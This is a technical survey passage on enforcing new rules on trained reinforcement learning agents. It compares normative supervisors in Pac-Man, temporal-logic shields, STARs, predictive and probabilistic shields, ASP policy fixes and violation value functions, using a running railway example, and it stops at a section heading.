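Sometimes every move is forbidden, for example when Pac-Man stands in a corridor with a scared ghost on each side. Stopping doesn't help, because a ghost could walk into him. The supervisor then looks for the "lesser evil". For each move, it assumes the move is obligatory, runs the prover again, and scores the move by the number of rules applied minus the number defeated. It passes the highest-scoring moves to the agent, which again picks by Q-value. The idea comes from the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila, who resolved conflicts between Vedic commands by preferring the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

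This step allows the supervisor to handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, the researchers added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still. They took a recorded position in which every move broke the original ban, with one ghost directly to the east and another around a corner to the north-west. Under the new norm, moving east or west broke two rules and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. However, the score does not measure how serious a violation is, so one grave violation counts for less than two trivial ones.

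In the railway example, the supervisor would derive a ban on "cross" at M but no ban at S, so the agent would get stuck as before. The logic is more useful if the rule has an exception. If a defeater lifted the ban in an emergency, the agent would cross at once because its Q-values never changed.

### How filtering worked in Pac-Man

The first tests used only 100 games per condition. The group then ran a larger study, training a Q-learning agent on 250 games and testing it on 1,000 for each set of norms. The agent estimated Q-values as a weighted sum of features such as the distance to a ghost. Pac-Man earned 10 points per pellet, 200 per ghost and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost one point per move.

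| Norms in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| No eating the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79 (all orange) |
| No eating ghosts, no entering power-pellet cells | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| No eating ghosts, no entering the regions around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The basic ban cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and left the win rate unchanged. With 1,000 games, chance alone typically moves the win rate by about one percentage point. The average score fell by 398 points, but about 340 of those points were bonuses for ghosts that Pac-Man no longer ate.

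Filtering works here because the norm seldom conflicts with winning. Pac-Man doesn't have to eat ghosts to clear the maze, it can usually collect the pellets by another route, and a blocked corridor opens again when the ghost moves on. Pac-Man can therefore nearly always still follow the original plan, perhaps a few steps late.

Pac-Man still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games, and the supervisor's records showed how most of these violations happened. The researchers proved that Pac-Man has no compliant move only when it is in a corridor or corner with a ghost on each side, or in a dead end with a ghost at the exit. If three directions are open, two ghosts cannot block them all.

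The early test records also show a case in which Pac-Man ate a ghost after a legal move. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell together, the ghost becomes scared before the game determines which eats the other. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no norm applied.

### Why one more norm cost most of the games

In the fourth row of the table, the researchers tried to prevent violations altogether by forbidding Pac-Man from eating power pellets, since ghosts become edible only when it eats one. Pac-Man could in principle still win, because power pellets don't count towards clearing the maze, but it won only 13.9% of its games. The 0% in the last row was expected, because that norm covered areas that also contained ordinary food pellets, which made winning impossible.

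The researchers give two explanations for the 13.9%. One is that the forbidden cells act as walls and create four new dead ends, where ordinary ghosts can trap Pac-Man. Eating the power pellet would save Pac-Man, but the norm takes precedence, so Pac-Man loses the game.

The other problem is the same as the railway problem. The Q-values were learned in a maze where Pac-Man could walk through those cells. When the filter removes the best move, Pac-Man takes the second best, which is sometimes to stop. It then stays there until something else in the game changes the ranking, and a ghost may reach it before then.

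Stopping is a natural second choice in a maze. Suppose that going forward is worth v, ignoring the small penalty for each move. Stopping once and then going forward is worth γv, while stepping back and returning takes two extra steps, so it is worth only γ²v. Learned values based on a few features won't follow this pattern exactly, but it shows why an agent may prefer standing still to looking for another route. This does little harm when the obstacle is a ghost, because the ghost soon leaves, but a forbidden cell is permanent, so the agent may stay stuck.

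The study did not measure how many lost games each explanation accounts for. Counting the games in which Pac-Man stood still next to a forbidden cell would help to separate them. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because better values would stop the agent from getting stuck but would not remove the four dead ends.

### Did Pac-Man keep learning during the tests?

These results apply to filtering after training only if the agent's Q-values stayed fixed during the test games. Neufeld and colleagues describe the agent as already trained when the supervisor is in use. Their game is a variation of course software from the University of California, Berkeley. In the Berkeley software, the comment in *learningAgents.py* for the number of training games is "no learning after these many episodes". The software then sets the learning rate and the exploration rate to 0.

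One passage in the larger study suggests the opposite. The researchers tested a norm that banned eating ghosts, but only until Pac-Man broke the ban, after which it lapsed for the rest of the game. Pac-Man violated this norm 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. The researchers judged the violation rate significantly higher than under the plain ban. They suggested that the extra rewards had affected the learner, which then got into more positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. The rewards could have had this effect only if the agent was still learning during the test games, or if the supervisor had already been active in training.

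Under the plain ban, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts in the same number of games. The difference of 12 may be due to chance, since it is only slightly larger than the typical variation between two counts of such rare events, which is about 10. Pac-Man ate 97 ghosts mostly because the norm allowed it to continue after the first one. The standard code and the description of the agent as already trained make it likely that learning had stopped, though the study does not confirm this. If learning did continue, 13.9% would be an even worse result, because the agent would have had up to 1,000 games to discover that the cells were closed.

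### Changing norms and recording violations

Filtering has practical advantages that a win rate does not measure. The designer can add, remove or reorder norms between steps. The norms do not change the agent's learned values, so removing one restores exactly the behaviour from before it was added. To remove a penalty that was trained into the values, the designer would have to know its size.

The supervisor also writes a report whenever it finds no compliant action. Each report contains the state of the game and the available moves, so that people can see later what went wrong. In the early tests, with a ban on eating the blue ghost but no others, Pac-Man still ate one blue ghost in 100 games. The researchers used the reports to find four risky points in the maze and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, but its win rate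 fell from 94% to 87%.

A sample of 100 games is too small to show whether compliance hurt performance. In the 1,000-game tests, Pac-Man won 90.1% of games with the extra norm and 89.3% without it, and ate no blue ghosts in either case. The researchers think the longer training kept the agent out of the risky places anyway.

Adding the extra norm is like rewriting the railway rule as a ban on entering M. In both cases, a person works out where the trouble starts and moves the prohibition back to that point. This is feasible in a maze with four such places. But the researchers point out that people can't always write suitable rules of this kind, and their power-pellet norm shows how a sensible precaution can go wrong.

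### What a filter does not foresee

A filter can also cause violations. For example, a self-driving car's planned route might include a private road that it may not enter. If the filter stops the car at the entrance, the car has to turn round, which wastes time. But if the street leading there is one-way, the car must either enter the private road or drive illegally back the way it came, even though every step so far was legal.

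*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* makes this criticism of the supervisor and adds that the agent has learned to predict rewards but not violations. When every option is illegal, the agent cannot predict which one will lead to further violations later, and the supervisor considers only the current step.

Sometimes the agent would have to break a norm now to break fewer overall. In a simulation of a travelling merchant, the norms forbid entering areas where bandits attack. On one map, the merchant can either enter one dangerous area and meet no more, or go round it and be forced through two others. A filter always makes the merchant go round, because it blocks the immediate violation. To choose the better route, the merchant needs to estimate future violations, which it can learn to do if the supervisor is active during training.

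How much filtering harms performance depends on how many alternatives the environment leaves the agent. In a smaller and simpler version of Pac-Man, filtering sharply reduced both the share of games won and the average score, even though the norms were of the same kind. Shields and policy fixes address this problem by looking ahead, whereas Neufeld and colleagues (2026) build norms into the training of deep Pac-Man agents.

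A person can also supply the foresight. *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2019) proposes a "social filter" that an agent learns from human teammates, who mark actions as unacceptable on a separate feedback channel. The agent tries its most effective action first, then the next most effective, until one passes the filter. The proposal assumes that people judge the long-term effects of an action as well as the action itself. A teammate who knew the railway line might therefore object to "short" at S, and the filter would block it in time. The abstract reports no experiments, so it is unclear how reliably people would judge long-term effects.

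### Faster and more expressive filters

Calling a theorem prover before every action takes time. In the Pac-Man study, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to check the norms, and choosing a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. These delays are acceptable in a game, but they add up over millions of steps.

A 2024 redesign of the supervisor does the reasoning in advance. For every combination of the facts that the norms mention, it stores the number of violations for each action in a table called a normative filter. At each step, the agent looks up its options and keeps those with the fewest violations. For the railway rule, the only relevant fact is whether the agent is at M. With five actions, the table has ten entries, all 0 except the entry for crossing at M, which is 1.

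For the travelling merchant, building the table took 484 milliseconds. Using it instead of the prover during training cut training time by 99.54% on average. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the size of the table. With five actions, ten facts give 5,120 entries and thirty give more than five billion. The designer also has to rebuild the table when the norms change, which is easy if it takes half a second.

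The redesign also corrected the definition of a violation. The original supervisor removed only actions that it could prove forbidden, which caused problems when an obligation could be met in several ways. Suppose the merchant has to negotiate with the bandits, and both handing over its goods and singing count as negotiating. The old translation made each of these actions obligatory. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each obligation also implied a ban on the other action, so the norms contradicted each other. For each action, the new version counts the obligations that would remain unmet if the agent took it. The count is zero for handing over the goods or singing, and one for fighting.

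Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, rebuilt the supervisor with answer set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions consistent with them. Norms become "weak constraints", which a solution may break for a penalty. Each has a level and a weight. A norm at a higher level always outranks those below it, and within a level the weights add up. The supervisor can therefore treat one serious violation as worse than any number of minor ones, or count three minor obligations as equal to a major one.

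In 1,000 games with the ban on eating ghosts, this version won 91.2% and ate 31 ghosts, while the original won 90.7% and ate 43. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The gain in speed is clearer, with an average running time of 6.7 seconds instead of 10.1.

When only the blue ghost was off limits, the new version probably did not win less often than the original supervisor. It won 90.6% of games, and the later figure for the supervisor is 89.3%. Hatschka and colleagues suggest that their Pac-Man loses some games to avoid eating a ghost, but the apparent drop comes from comparing 90.6% with the supervisor's 94% in the original 100-game test.

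They also describe a kind of norm that their method handles poorly. An obligation to keep a child dry, for example, rules out pouring water on the child, but it may also require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming. To encode this obligation as a filter on single actions, the programmer has to work out in advance which harmless-looking actions lead to the child getting wet.

### Explaining a filtered decision

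A filter built on explicit rules makes it possible to explain why an action was removed. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds a module that explains why an agent took one action and not another. The paper tests it on a simulated taxi that earns rewards for delivering passengers and sometimes has to deal with a hurricane.

In one example, a passenger asks to go east to a hotel, but the taxi heads west towards a shelter. The norms require the taxi to be at the passenger's destination and, in an emergency, to be somewhere safe. Until it reaches each place, it must be heading there. Going west breaks three obligations, because the taxi is not at the destination, not heading for it and not yet safe. Going east also breaks three, so the module can't choose by counting violations. It instead compares the values behind the norms. The designer has ranked safety above duty, so the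 taxi goes west.

The explanation first lists the facts, the obligations and the number of violations for each action. It then traces the reasoning from the hurricane to the emergency to the obligation to seek safety, and shows why the passenger's preferred action is not chosen. To create the conflict, the researchers left out an exception that would have suspended the duty to the passenger during an emergency.

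Over 100 test episodes, the taxi delivered its passenger 98% of the time without the module and 55% with it. Average violations per episode fell from about 20 to 14. With the module, the taxi never headed away from safety, but it spent more than twice as many steps away from the destination with a passenger on board. Neufeld and van Berkel note that it sometimes ran out of time because it had waited too long in a safe place. Some of that waiting was presumably right during a hurricane, so not all of the missed deliveries were mistakes.

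The module explains one step at a time. It could correctly explain why the railway agent was waiting at M, which is that the rule forbids crossing. It could not adequately explain why the agent had taken the short route, because neither option violates the rule at that step and the only difference is between the values 9 and 8.1. A useful explanation would mention that the 9 depends on a crossing two steps into the plan, but Neufeld and van Berkel leave explanations that extend over time to future work.

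## Can a system that looks ahead keep a trained policy within new rules?

An action filter fails on the railway because it applies the rule only at M, after the agent has gone the wrong way. A shield checks in advance whether each action would leave the agent still able to obey the rule. Like a filter, it leaves the trained policy unchanged, but it needs a model of where actions lead.

### How a shield finds the safe actions

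The designer first writes the rule in a temporal logic, usually linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). The ban on crossing at M is G ¬crossed, where ¬ means "not". *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety formula as one for which any violation becomes certain after finitely many steps. The ban is a safety formula because once the agent crosses, it cannot undo the violation.

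If a rule depends on the past, the designer can add a small automaton to the state, as Neufeld and colleagues do. For a rule that permits one crossing per day, the automaton moves from "not yet crossed" to "crossed once" to "violated", so M before the first crossing and M after it become different states.

The shield then comes from a simple calculation:

1. Remove every state in which the agent has broken the rule.
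2. Remove every state in which all available actions could lead to a removed state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

In the states that remain, the shield permits an action only if all its possible next states also remain. Every remaining state has at least one such action, so the agent can obey the rule indefinitely. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this local check is enough to guarantee safety over the whole run. The shield also never interferes with a policy that already obeys the rule.

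Suppose the railway agent is a vehicle that cannot stop at M. Its only action there is then to cross, so step 2 removes M and the shield blocks "short" at S. The agent takes the long route and earns 8.1. A shield would also keep the previous section's self-driving car out of the one-way street, because every way out of that street is illegal.

### Why a safety shield leaves the agent waiting at M

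In the original task the agent can wait at M without breaking a rule, so the calculation keeps M and the shield permits "short". The agent goes to M, the shield blocks "cross", and the agent waits there forever, earning a return of 0, as it did with the filter.

A requirement to reach the goal, written F goal, is missing. It is not a safety formula, because it could still come true later no matter how long the agent has waited. The agent therefore never reaches a step where it has definitely violated the formula.

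The designer can combine the two requirements by working backwards from the goal using only permitted actions. This adds B to the set, then A, then S. M is excluded because crossing was its only way out, so the shield now blocks "short" and the agent takes the long route.

Blocking actions is not always enough. In the previous section's variant with an underpass from M to the goal, M belongs to the set and "short" is permitted, but the agent could wait at M forever without leaving the set. The shield has to make it enter the underpass at some point, but "eventually" sets no deadline for this.

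A deadline avoids this difficulty. "Reach the goal within 20 steps" is a safety formula, because an agent that has not arrived by step 20 has broken it. But the model's states then have to include the step count, which can make the model about 20 times as large. The designer also has to choose a realistic deadline, since a deadline of two steps would rule out the long route.

### Shields during training and afterwards

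A plain safety shield is enough for the railway if it is present during training. At M the agent can only wait, so it learns that "short" is worth 0 and takes the long route. The agent gets stuck only if it learned its values before the shield was added.

Much of the research concerns training, where the main aim is to prevent accidents while the agent explores. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained agents to cross slippery ground next to lava. Agents without a shield reached a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training. Agents with a shield rarely did, and earned high rewards earlier.

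The terminology is confusing because researchers define the same terms differently. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use "pre-shielding" for shields applied during training and "post-shielding" for shields applied to a finished policy. Pranger and Könighofer use "pre-shield" for a shield that restricts the agent's options before it chooses and "post-shield" for one that replaces a bad choice afterwards, and either kind can be applied to a finished policy.

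### Enforcing "eventually" on a finished policy

STARs, a method from Anand and colleagues, enforces both bans and "eventually" requirements on a trained policy. It needs the requirement, the policy's action probabilities in the current state, and a map of which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities, the rewards or the policy's internal workings.

From the map, an algorithm computes a "strategy template", which puts three kinds of condition on actions:

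- The agent must never take an unsafe action.
- It may take a "co-live" action only a limited number of times.
- If it keeps returning to the states where a "live" group of actions is available, it must keep taking actions from that group.

At each step, the shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. It lowers the probability of a co-live action each time the agent takes it, and raises the probability of live actions each time the agent does not take them. An enforcement parameter, written *g* here to distinguish it from the discount factor, sets the size of these changes. The shield then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, drops any action whose probability is at or below a small threshold, and rescales again.

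In the underpass variant, suppose the policy at M crosses with probability 0.6, waits with 0.3 and enters the underpass with 0.1. Crossing is unsafe and entering the underpass is live. With a threshold of 0.1, the chance of entering rises as follows:

| Times the agent has waited | Chance of entering, *g* = 0.1 | Chance of entering, *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 79% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
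| 3 | 57% | 100% |
| 10 | 79% | 100% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% |

Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent meets the requirement if it starts in a state from which it can do so. The guarantee holds for every possible random outcome in one version of the method and with probability 1 in the other. If there is no underpass, an agent already at M when the ban takes effect has no such guarantee.

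On the original railway, the template marks "short" as unsafe, so the agent takes the long route. A greedy policy needs a small adjustment first, because it gives "short" a probability of 1, and removing "short" leaves no probability to rescale. Anand and colleagues suggest adding a small amount to every action's probability. If several safe actions remained, this would make them equally likely and lose the Q-function's ranking of them. A designer who has the Q-values could keep the ranking by turning them into a softmax policy.

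They also prove that, under certain conditions, the reward can stay as close to the original as the designer likes. For discounted rewards, the agent must be able to meet the requirement from every state. A small enough *g* then leaves its behaviour almost unchanged until discounting has made the remaining rewards negligible, and the agent meets the requirement after that. For average reward over an endless run, the agent must also be able to get from any state to any other, so that it can return to earning rewards after each detour to meet the requirement.

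A ban never satisfies the first condition, because once the agent breaks the ban, it can no longer comply. So for a ban added after training, the theorems guarantee compliance but not reward. In the underpass variant, the shield permits "short", even though it is now worth at most 7.29 and the long route is worth 8.1. Anand and colleagues suggest handling bans during training and adding only "eventually" requirements later.

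Their main experiment used 383 random grid worlds, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. They trained a robot to maximise its average reward, then required it to keep returning to a marked region. Over runs of 100,000 steps, they compared STARs with a method that makes the policy more random. For a similar reward, STARs visited the region much more often. A higher *g* led to more visits and less reward, and the trade-off was steeper when the region was far from the rewards. In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had learned to touch down safely anywhere and was then required to land on the pad.

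Most of the computation happens before the agent acts. For a requirement such as repeatedly returning to a region, the time to compute the template grows polynomially with the number of states. At run time, the shield only updates counters and rescales probabilities.

### Choosing among safe actions by simulation

STARs ensures that the agent arrives, but does not search for the best permitted route. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, use simulation to correct the learned values. Dyna-Q is a form of Q-learning that also learns a model of the environment and trains on experience simulated with it. Their shield requires the trained Q-table, a model that predicts the next state and reward, and a fallback controller known to be safe.

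At each step, the shield checks whether the greedy policy would stay safe for the next N + 1 actions. If it would, the agent acts as usual. Otherwise, the shield copies the Q-values of nearby states and runs simulated Q-learning updates on the copy, with the fallback replacing every unsafe action. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value in the copy, subject to a final safety check.

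With N = 0, the check at S covers only "short", which is safe, so the railway agent still gets stuck at M. With N = 1, the check also covers the crossing, and the shield starts simulating. Choosing "cross" at M now has the same result as waiting, so its value falls from 10 to 9 in the first update (at a learning rate of 1). After two more updates at M and one at S, "short" has a value of 7.29 and the agent takes the long route. The shield changes only a copy of the values, so the originals are still there if someone lifts the ban.

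Jin and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the safety rule if it starts in a state the fallback controller can handle. This guarantee does not depend on the simulated rewards, because the safety check comes last. The actions are also optimal if the model is complete, the horizon covers everything the agent can reach, the environment does not change, and the simulation runs long enough with suitable settings.

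They tested the shield on grids of 6 × 6 or 7 × 7 cells. In the first task, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. In the second, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third step. The table gives path length as a multiple of the shortest possible path, averaged over six starting cells:

| Method | Path length, obstacles | Seconds per step, obstacles | Path length, gate | Seconds per step, gate |
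|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained agent | 1.000 | 0.718 | 1.354 | 0.729 |
| Shield that only stops the agent | never arrives | – | 1.000 | 0.747 |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrives | – | 1.073 | 0.862 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.150 | 1.058 | 0.936 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.764 | 1.050 | 0.965 |

The first task closely resembles the railway. With the simple shield, the agent stops in front of the obstacles and never moves again. Look-ahead with N = 0 does not free it, but N = 1 does. The agent still takes slightly longer paths because it sometimes picks a random safe action to avoid endless loops. In the second task, the simple shield does best because waiting is the right decision. If the gate stayed closed until step 7 or later, going around would be better.

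A horizon of N = 1 was enough because the crossing was close to S, where the routes divided. If the crossing were ten steps beyond S, the shield would have to look ten steps further ahead to choose correctly at S. Moving obstacles make looking ahead much harder. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of even the larger grid.

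### Planning a policy fix

Both methods so far assume the agent can always obey the rule. Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, also cover norms the agent may be unable to obey. They define a policy fix as a change to the policy that minimises the total penalty for future violations in the worst case. If several changes do equally well, they prefer the one closest to the agent's own ranking of actions. A "strict" fix has no violations, while a "utility-based" fix weighs violations against reward.

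Finding such a plan over an unlimited future is extremely hard, so the planner looks only *k* steps ahead and usually plans again after each step. It needs the current state, the agent's ranking of actions from its Q-table, a penalty for each norm violation, and a description of what each action could lead to, without probabilities.

Adam and Eiter write the planning problem in answer set programming, the method that Hatschka and colleagues used to rebuild the normative supervisor. One part of the program generates a sequence of actions, and another searches for any behaviour of the environment that would make the sequence violate a norm. If the solver finds such behaviour, it either rejects or penalizes the sequence.

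Planning doesn't help the railway agent if the planner considers only violations and the agent's ranking of actions. "Short, wait, wait" violates nothing and begins with the action the agent ranks highest, so the planner would choose it however far it looked ahead, unless the plan had to reach the goal. Adam and Eiter's experiments therefore include a bonus for reaching the target and a penalty for returning to the same state. If the penalty is large enough, a two-step plan is sufficient, because "short, wait" repeats M while "long, continue" repeats no state.

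Their first test was Gardener, a game in which an agent walks to a target cell and kills any plant or frog it steps on. The agent learned only to arrive quickly, and the norm against killing came later. These results are for 100 × 100 grids, with the planner considering cells up to five away:

| Steps planned | Plants killed, no frogs on the grid | Milliseconds per step | Plants and frogs killed, both on the grid | Milliseconds per step |
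|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 11.2 | 0 | 6.80 | 47 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 268 | 3.02 | 424 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 270 | 2.62 | 508 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 283 | 1.66 | 1,424 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 411 | 1.68 | 6,528 |

Longer plans clearly help when only plants are involved. Frogs move unpredictably, so the planner has to consider every path they might take, which raises planning time to 6.5 seconds per step, after a 55-second start-up. With frogs, planning six steps ahead instead of four did not improve results. Considering only cells up to three away was faster and slightly better, with 1.50 deaths at 1.4 seconds per step. Carrying out two steps of each plan before planning again roughly halved the time, with little loss of compliance.

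Another test used Pac-Man with the norm against eating ghosts. The normative supervisor corresponds to planning a single step, so comparing it with longer plans shows how much looking ahead adds. In 1,000 games on a large maze with four ghosts, the original policy ate 2.28 ghosts per game and won 81% of the time. Planning one step reduced the ghosts eaten to 0.09 per game but lowered the win rate to 78%. Planning six steps reduced the ghosts eaten to 0.03 per game and raised the win rate to 88%. The average computation time stayed within 54 milliseconds.

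That win rate is higher than the original policy's, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The planner may also have steered Pac-Man away from positions where ordinary ghosts could trap it. The average score was still lower with the norm (2,212) than without it (2,581), because eating ghosts earns points.

The third test used a network router that decides what to keep in its cache. One norm required it to remove low-priority content after 10 time steps, and another required it to keep high-priority content for at least 20. The underlying policy was a standard rule that discards whatever has gone unused longest, so this test involved no learning. Across five scenarios, three-step plans reduced low-priority violations from 5,290 to 370 and high-priority violations from 287 to 88. All 88 came from one scenario with more priority content than the cache could hold. Total cache hits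 fell only from 25 to 24.

Adam and Eiter see policy fixes as an interim measure until someone retrains the agent. Their plans have no guarantee beyond the *k* steps they cover, so an agent can still follow a series of harmless plans into a position where every continuation violates a norm.

### What happens when the model is incomplete or wrong

All three methods require some knowledge of where actions lead, which Q-learning and PPO do not store. STARs requires the least because it uses only the possible transitions. Adam and Eiter's method requires a logic program that describes the domain. Pranger and Könighofer call modelling the main remaining barrier to using shields. Someone has to write the model in a specialised language, leave out details that don't affect safety, and translate the agent's observations into the model's states. Their software also works only for small state spaces,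 because it stores every state individually.

A designer might try to build the map from the trained agent's logs. The trained railway agent always takes the short route and crosses, so its logs contain neither the long route nor waiting. A map built from them would show no permitted way to the goal, and the designer could not compute a shield. Logs from early training, when the agent was still exploring, would be more useful.

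A map can also contain mistakes. If it includes a transition that cannot happen, a safety shield is more restrictive than necessary. If it omits a real one, such as the agent sometimes slipping off an icy footbridge onto the track, the guarantee fails. For "eventually" requirements, including a transition that cannot happen is also dangerous. If the map shows a footbridge that has since closed, the shield sends the agent to A, where it gets stuck. The designer therefore needs a map that includes every transition that might cause harm, but only routes the agent can rely on. Anand and colleagues leave building such maps to future work.

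### Rules that allow some risk

In a realistic model, almost every action has a tiny chance of causing harm, so a classical shield might block nearly everything. Probabilistic shields allow a limited risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer calculate how likely a violation is if the agent takes an action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield allows the action if this risk is within a threshold. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

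The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the total risk can be much higher. If the threshold is 1% and an agent takes 100 actions that each carry a 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Heck and colleagues show that another common design, which limits how much riskier an action may be than the safest choice, also fails to guarantee any limit on total risk.

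They prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee an overall limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with an action that always causes an accident, and the rule allows an accident in at most half of all runs. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms is safe, but a policy that takes it in both always has an accident. When the agent is in the left room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one, so blocking the action could change a safe policy and allowing it could permit an unsafe one.

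The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by requiring the agent to divide a "violation budget", here 50%, among the possible next states before the coin lands. The agent could assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which averages 50%. The shield can then allow the dangerous action in the left room and block it in the right. Under mild assumptions, the paper proves that this method permits every safe policy and no others. But a policy trained before the rule existed doesn't divide a budget this way, so the designer would have to add a component that does.

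### Shields built on learned probabilities

In the same paper, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues learn a range for each unknown transition probability and assume the worst case within it. A single best estimate can make a dangerous action look safe. For example, an action with a 5% risk of an accident has about an 8% chance of causing none in 50 trials, and the simplest estimate of its risk would then be 0. In their experiments, shields based on ranges kept the agent safe and allowed it to earn more reward as the data grew, while shields based on single estimates sometimes let it violate the safety requirement.

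Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute such ranges from a fixed set of recorded data, which may be all a designer has after training. The designer chooses the probability, such as 95%, that the true model lies within all the ranges at once. This guarantee assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible.

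The ranges shrink slowly. After *n* trials of an action, a standard bound puts the true probability within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed frequency, except with probability δ. Suppose an action has led to an accident in 1% of trials, the shield's limit is 5%, and δ is 0.001. After 1,000 trials the risk could still be about 7%, so the shield blocks the action. After 10,000 trials it is at most about 3%, and the shield permits it. An Atari agent like those of Nagarajan and colleagues tries each rejected action about once in 1,800 visits to a state, so 10,000 trials would take 18 million visits. A cautious shield may therefore block the very alternatives that the new rule makes necessary, simply because the agent has seldom tried them.

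Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well shields work when the map is known but the probabilities have to be learned. They applied the shield during training and updated it every 1,000 episodes, so the agent could adapt to it, which a finished policy cannot do. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. The results, averaged over 100 repetitions, depended heavily on how far ahead the shield looked:

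| Steps of look-ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At the crossroads, looking 75 steps ahead was no better than having no shield, because the agent had to choose a road before the danger was within 75 steps. The railway agent faces the same problem at S on a much smaller scale. In the gravity task, each extension of the look-ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. With a shield that had to learn the probabilities, it earned less than half as much at a similar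 level of safety.

The shields were meant to keep the risk below 5%, but in a task about avoiding another aircraft, 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues' default method for estimating ranges has no statistical guarantee, and their shield doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. The shield also has to allow the least risky action when every action exceeds the limit.

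*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model. It learns a second value function, which estimates the lowest future cost the agent can still achieve after each action, and uses it to keep the expected total cost within a budget. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the excess could be as large as 20, twice the budget of 10 used in four of the paper's six tests.

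In practice the method did much better than this bound. On two simulated running tasks it stayed within the budget throughout training, and on two circling tasks it did so after a few steps. On two harder tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, it was less reliable but still safer than every alternative except one that earned almost no reward. But the guarantee depends on the largest error for any action, and a trained agent's estimates are usually worst for actions it has rarely tried.

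## Can a constraint be added by combining separately learned value functions?

A shield needs a model to work out where an action leads. A designer without one can instead learn a second value function for the new rule. The violation value of an action, written D(s,a), is the expected discounted number of times the agent will break the rule if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. The designer can learn it like a Q-function, with a reward of 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise. A replay memory may be enough, provided that it includes the actions in question. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

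$$Q(s,a) - w\,D(s,a),$$

where the weight w is the penalty for each violation, in units of reward.

The trained railway agent takes "short" and then crosses. Its policy gives these values:

| State and action | Task value | Violation value | Combined, w = 5 | Combined, w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, short | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | −9 |
| S, long | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| M, cross | 10 | 1 | 5 | −10 |
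| M, wait | 9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | −9 |

With any weight above 1, the agent takes the long way. The violation value of 0.9 for "short" at S already accounts for the violation at M, which an action filter could not do. If the agent starts at M, however, only a weight above 10 stops it from crossing, because crossing earns a reward of 10.

"Wait" has a violation value of 0.9 because the old policy would cross one step later. With a weight above 10, the agent waits to postpone the penalty. At the next step it makes the same comparison and waits again, so the predicted crossing never happens.

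### Why one combination may not be enough

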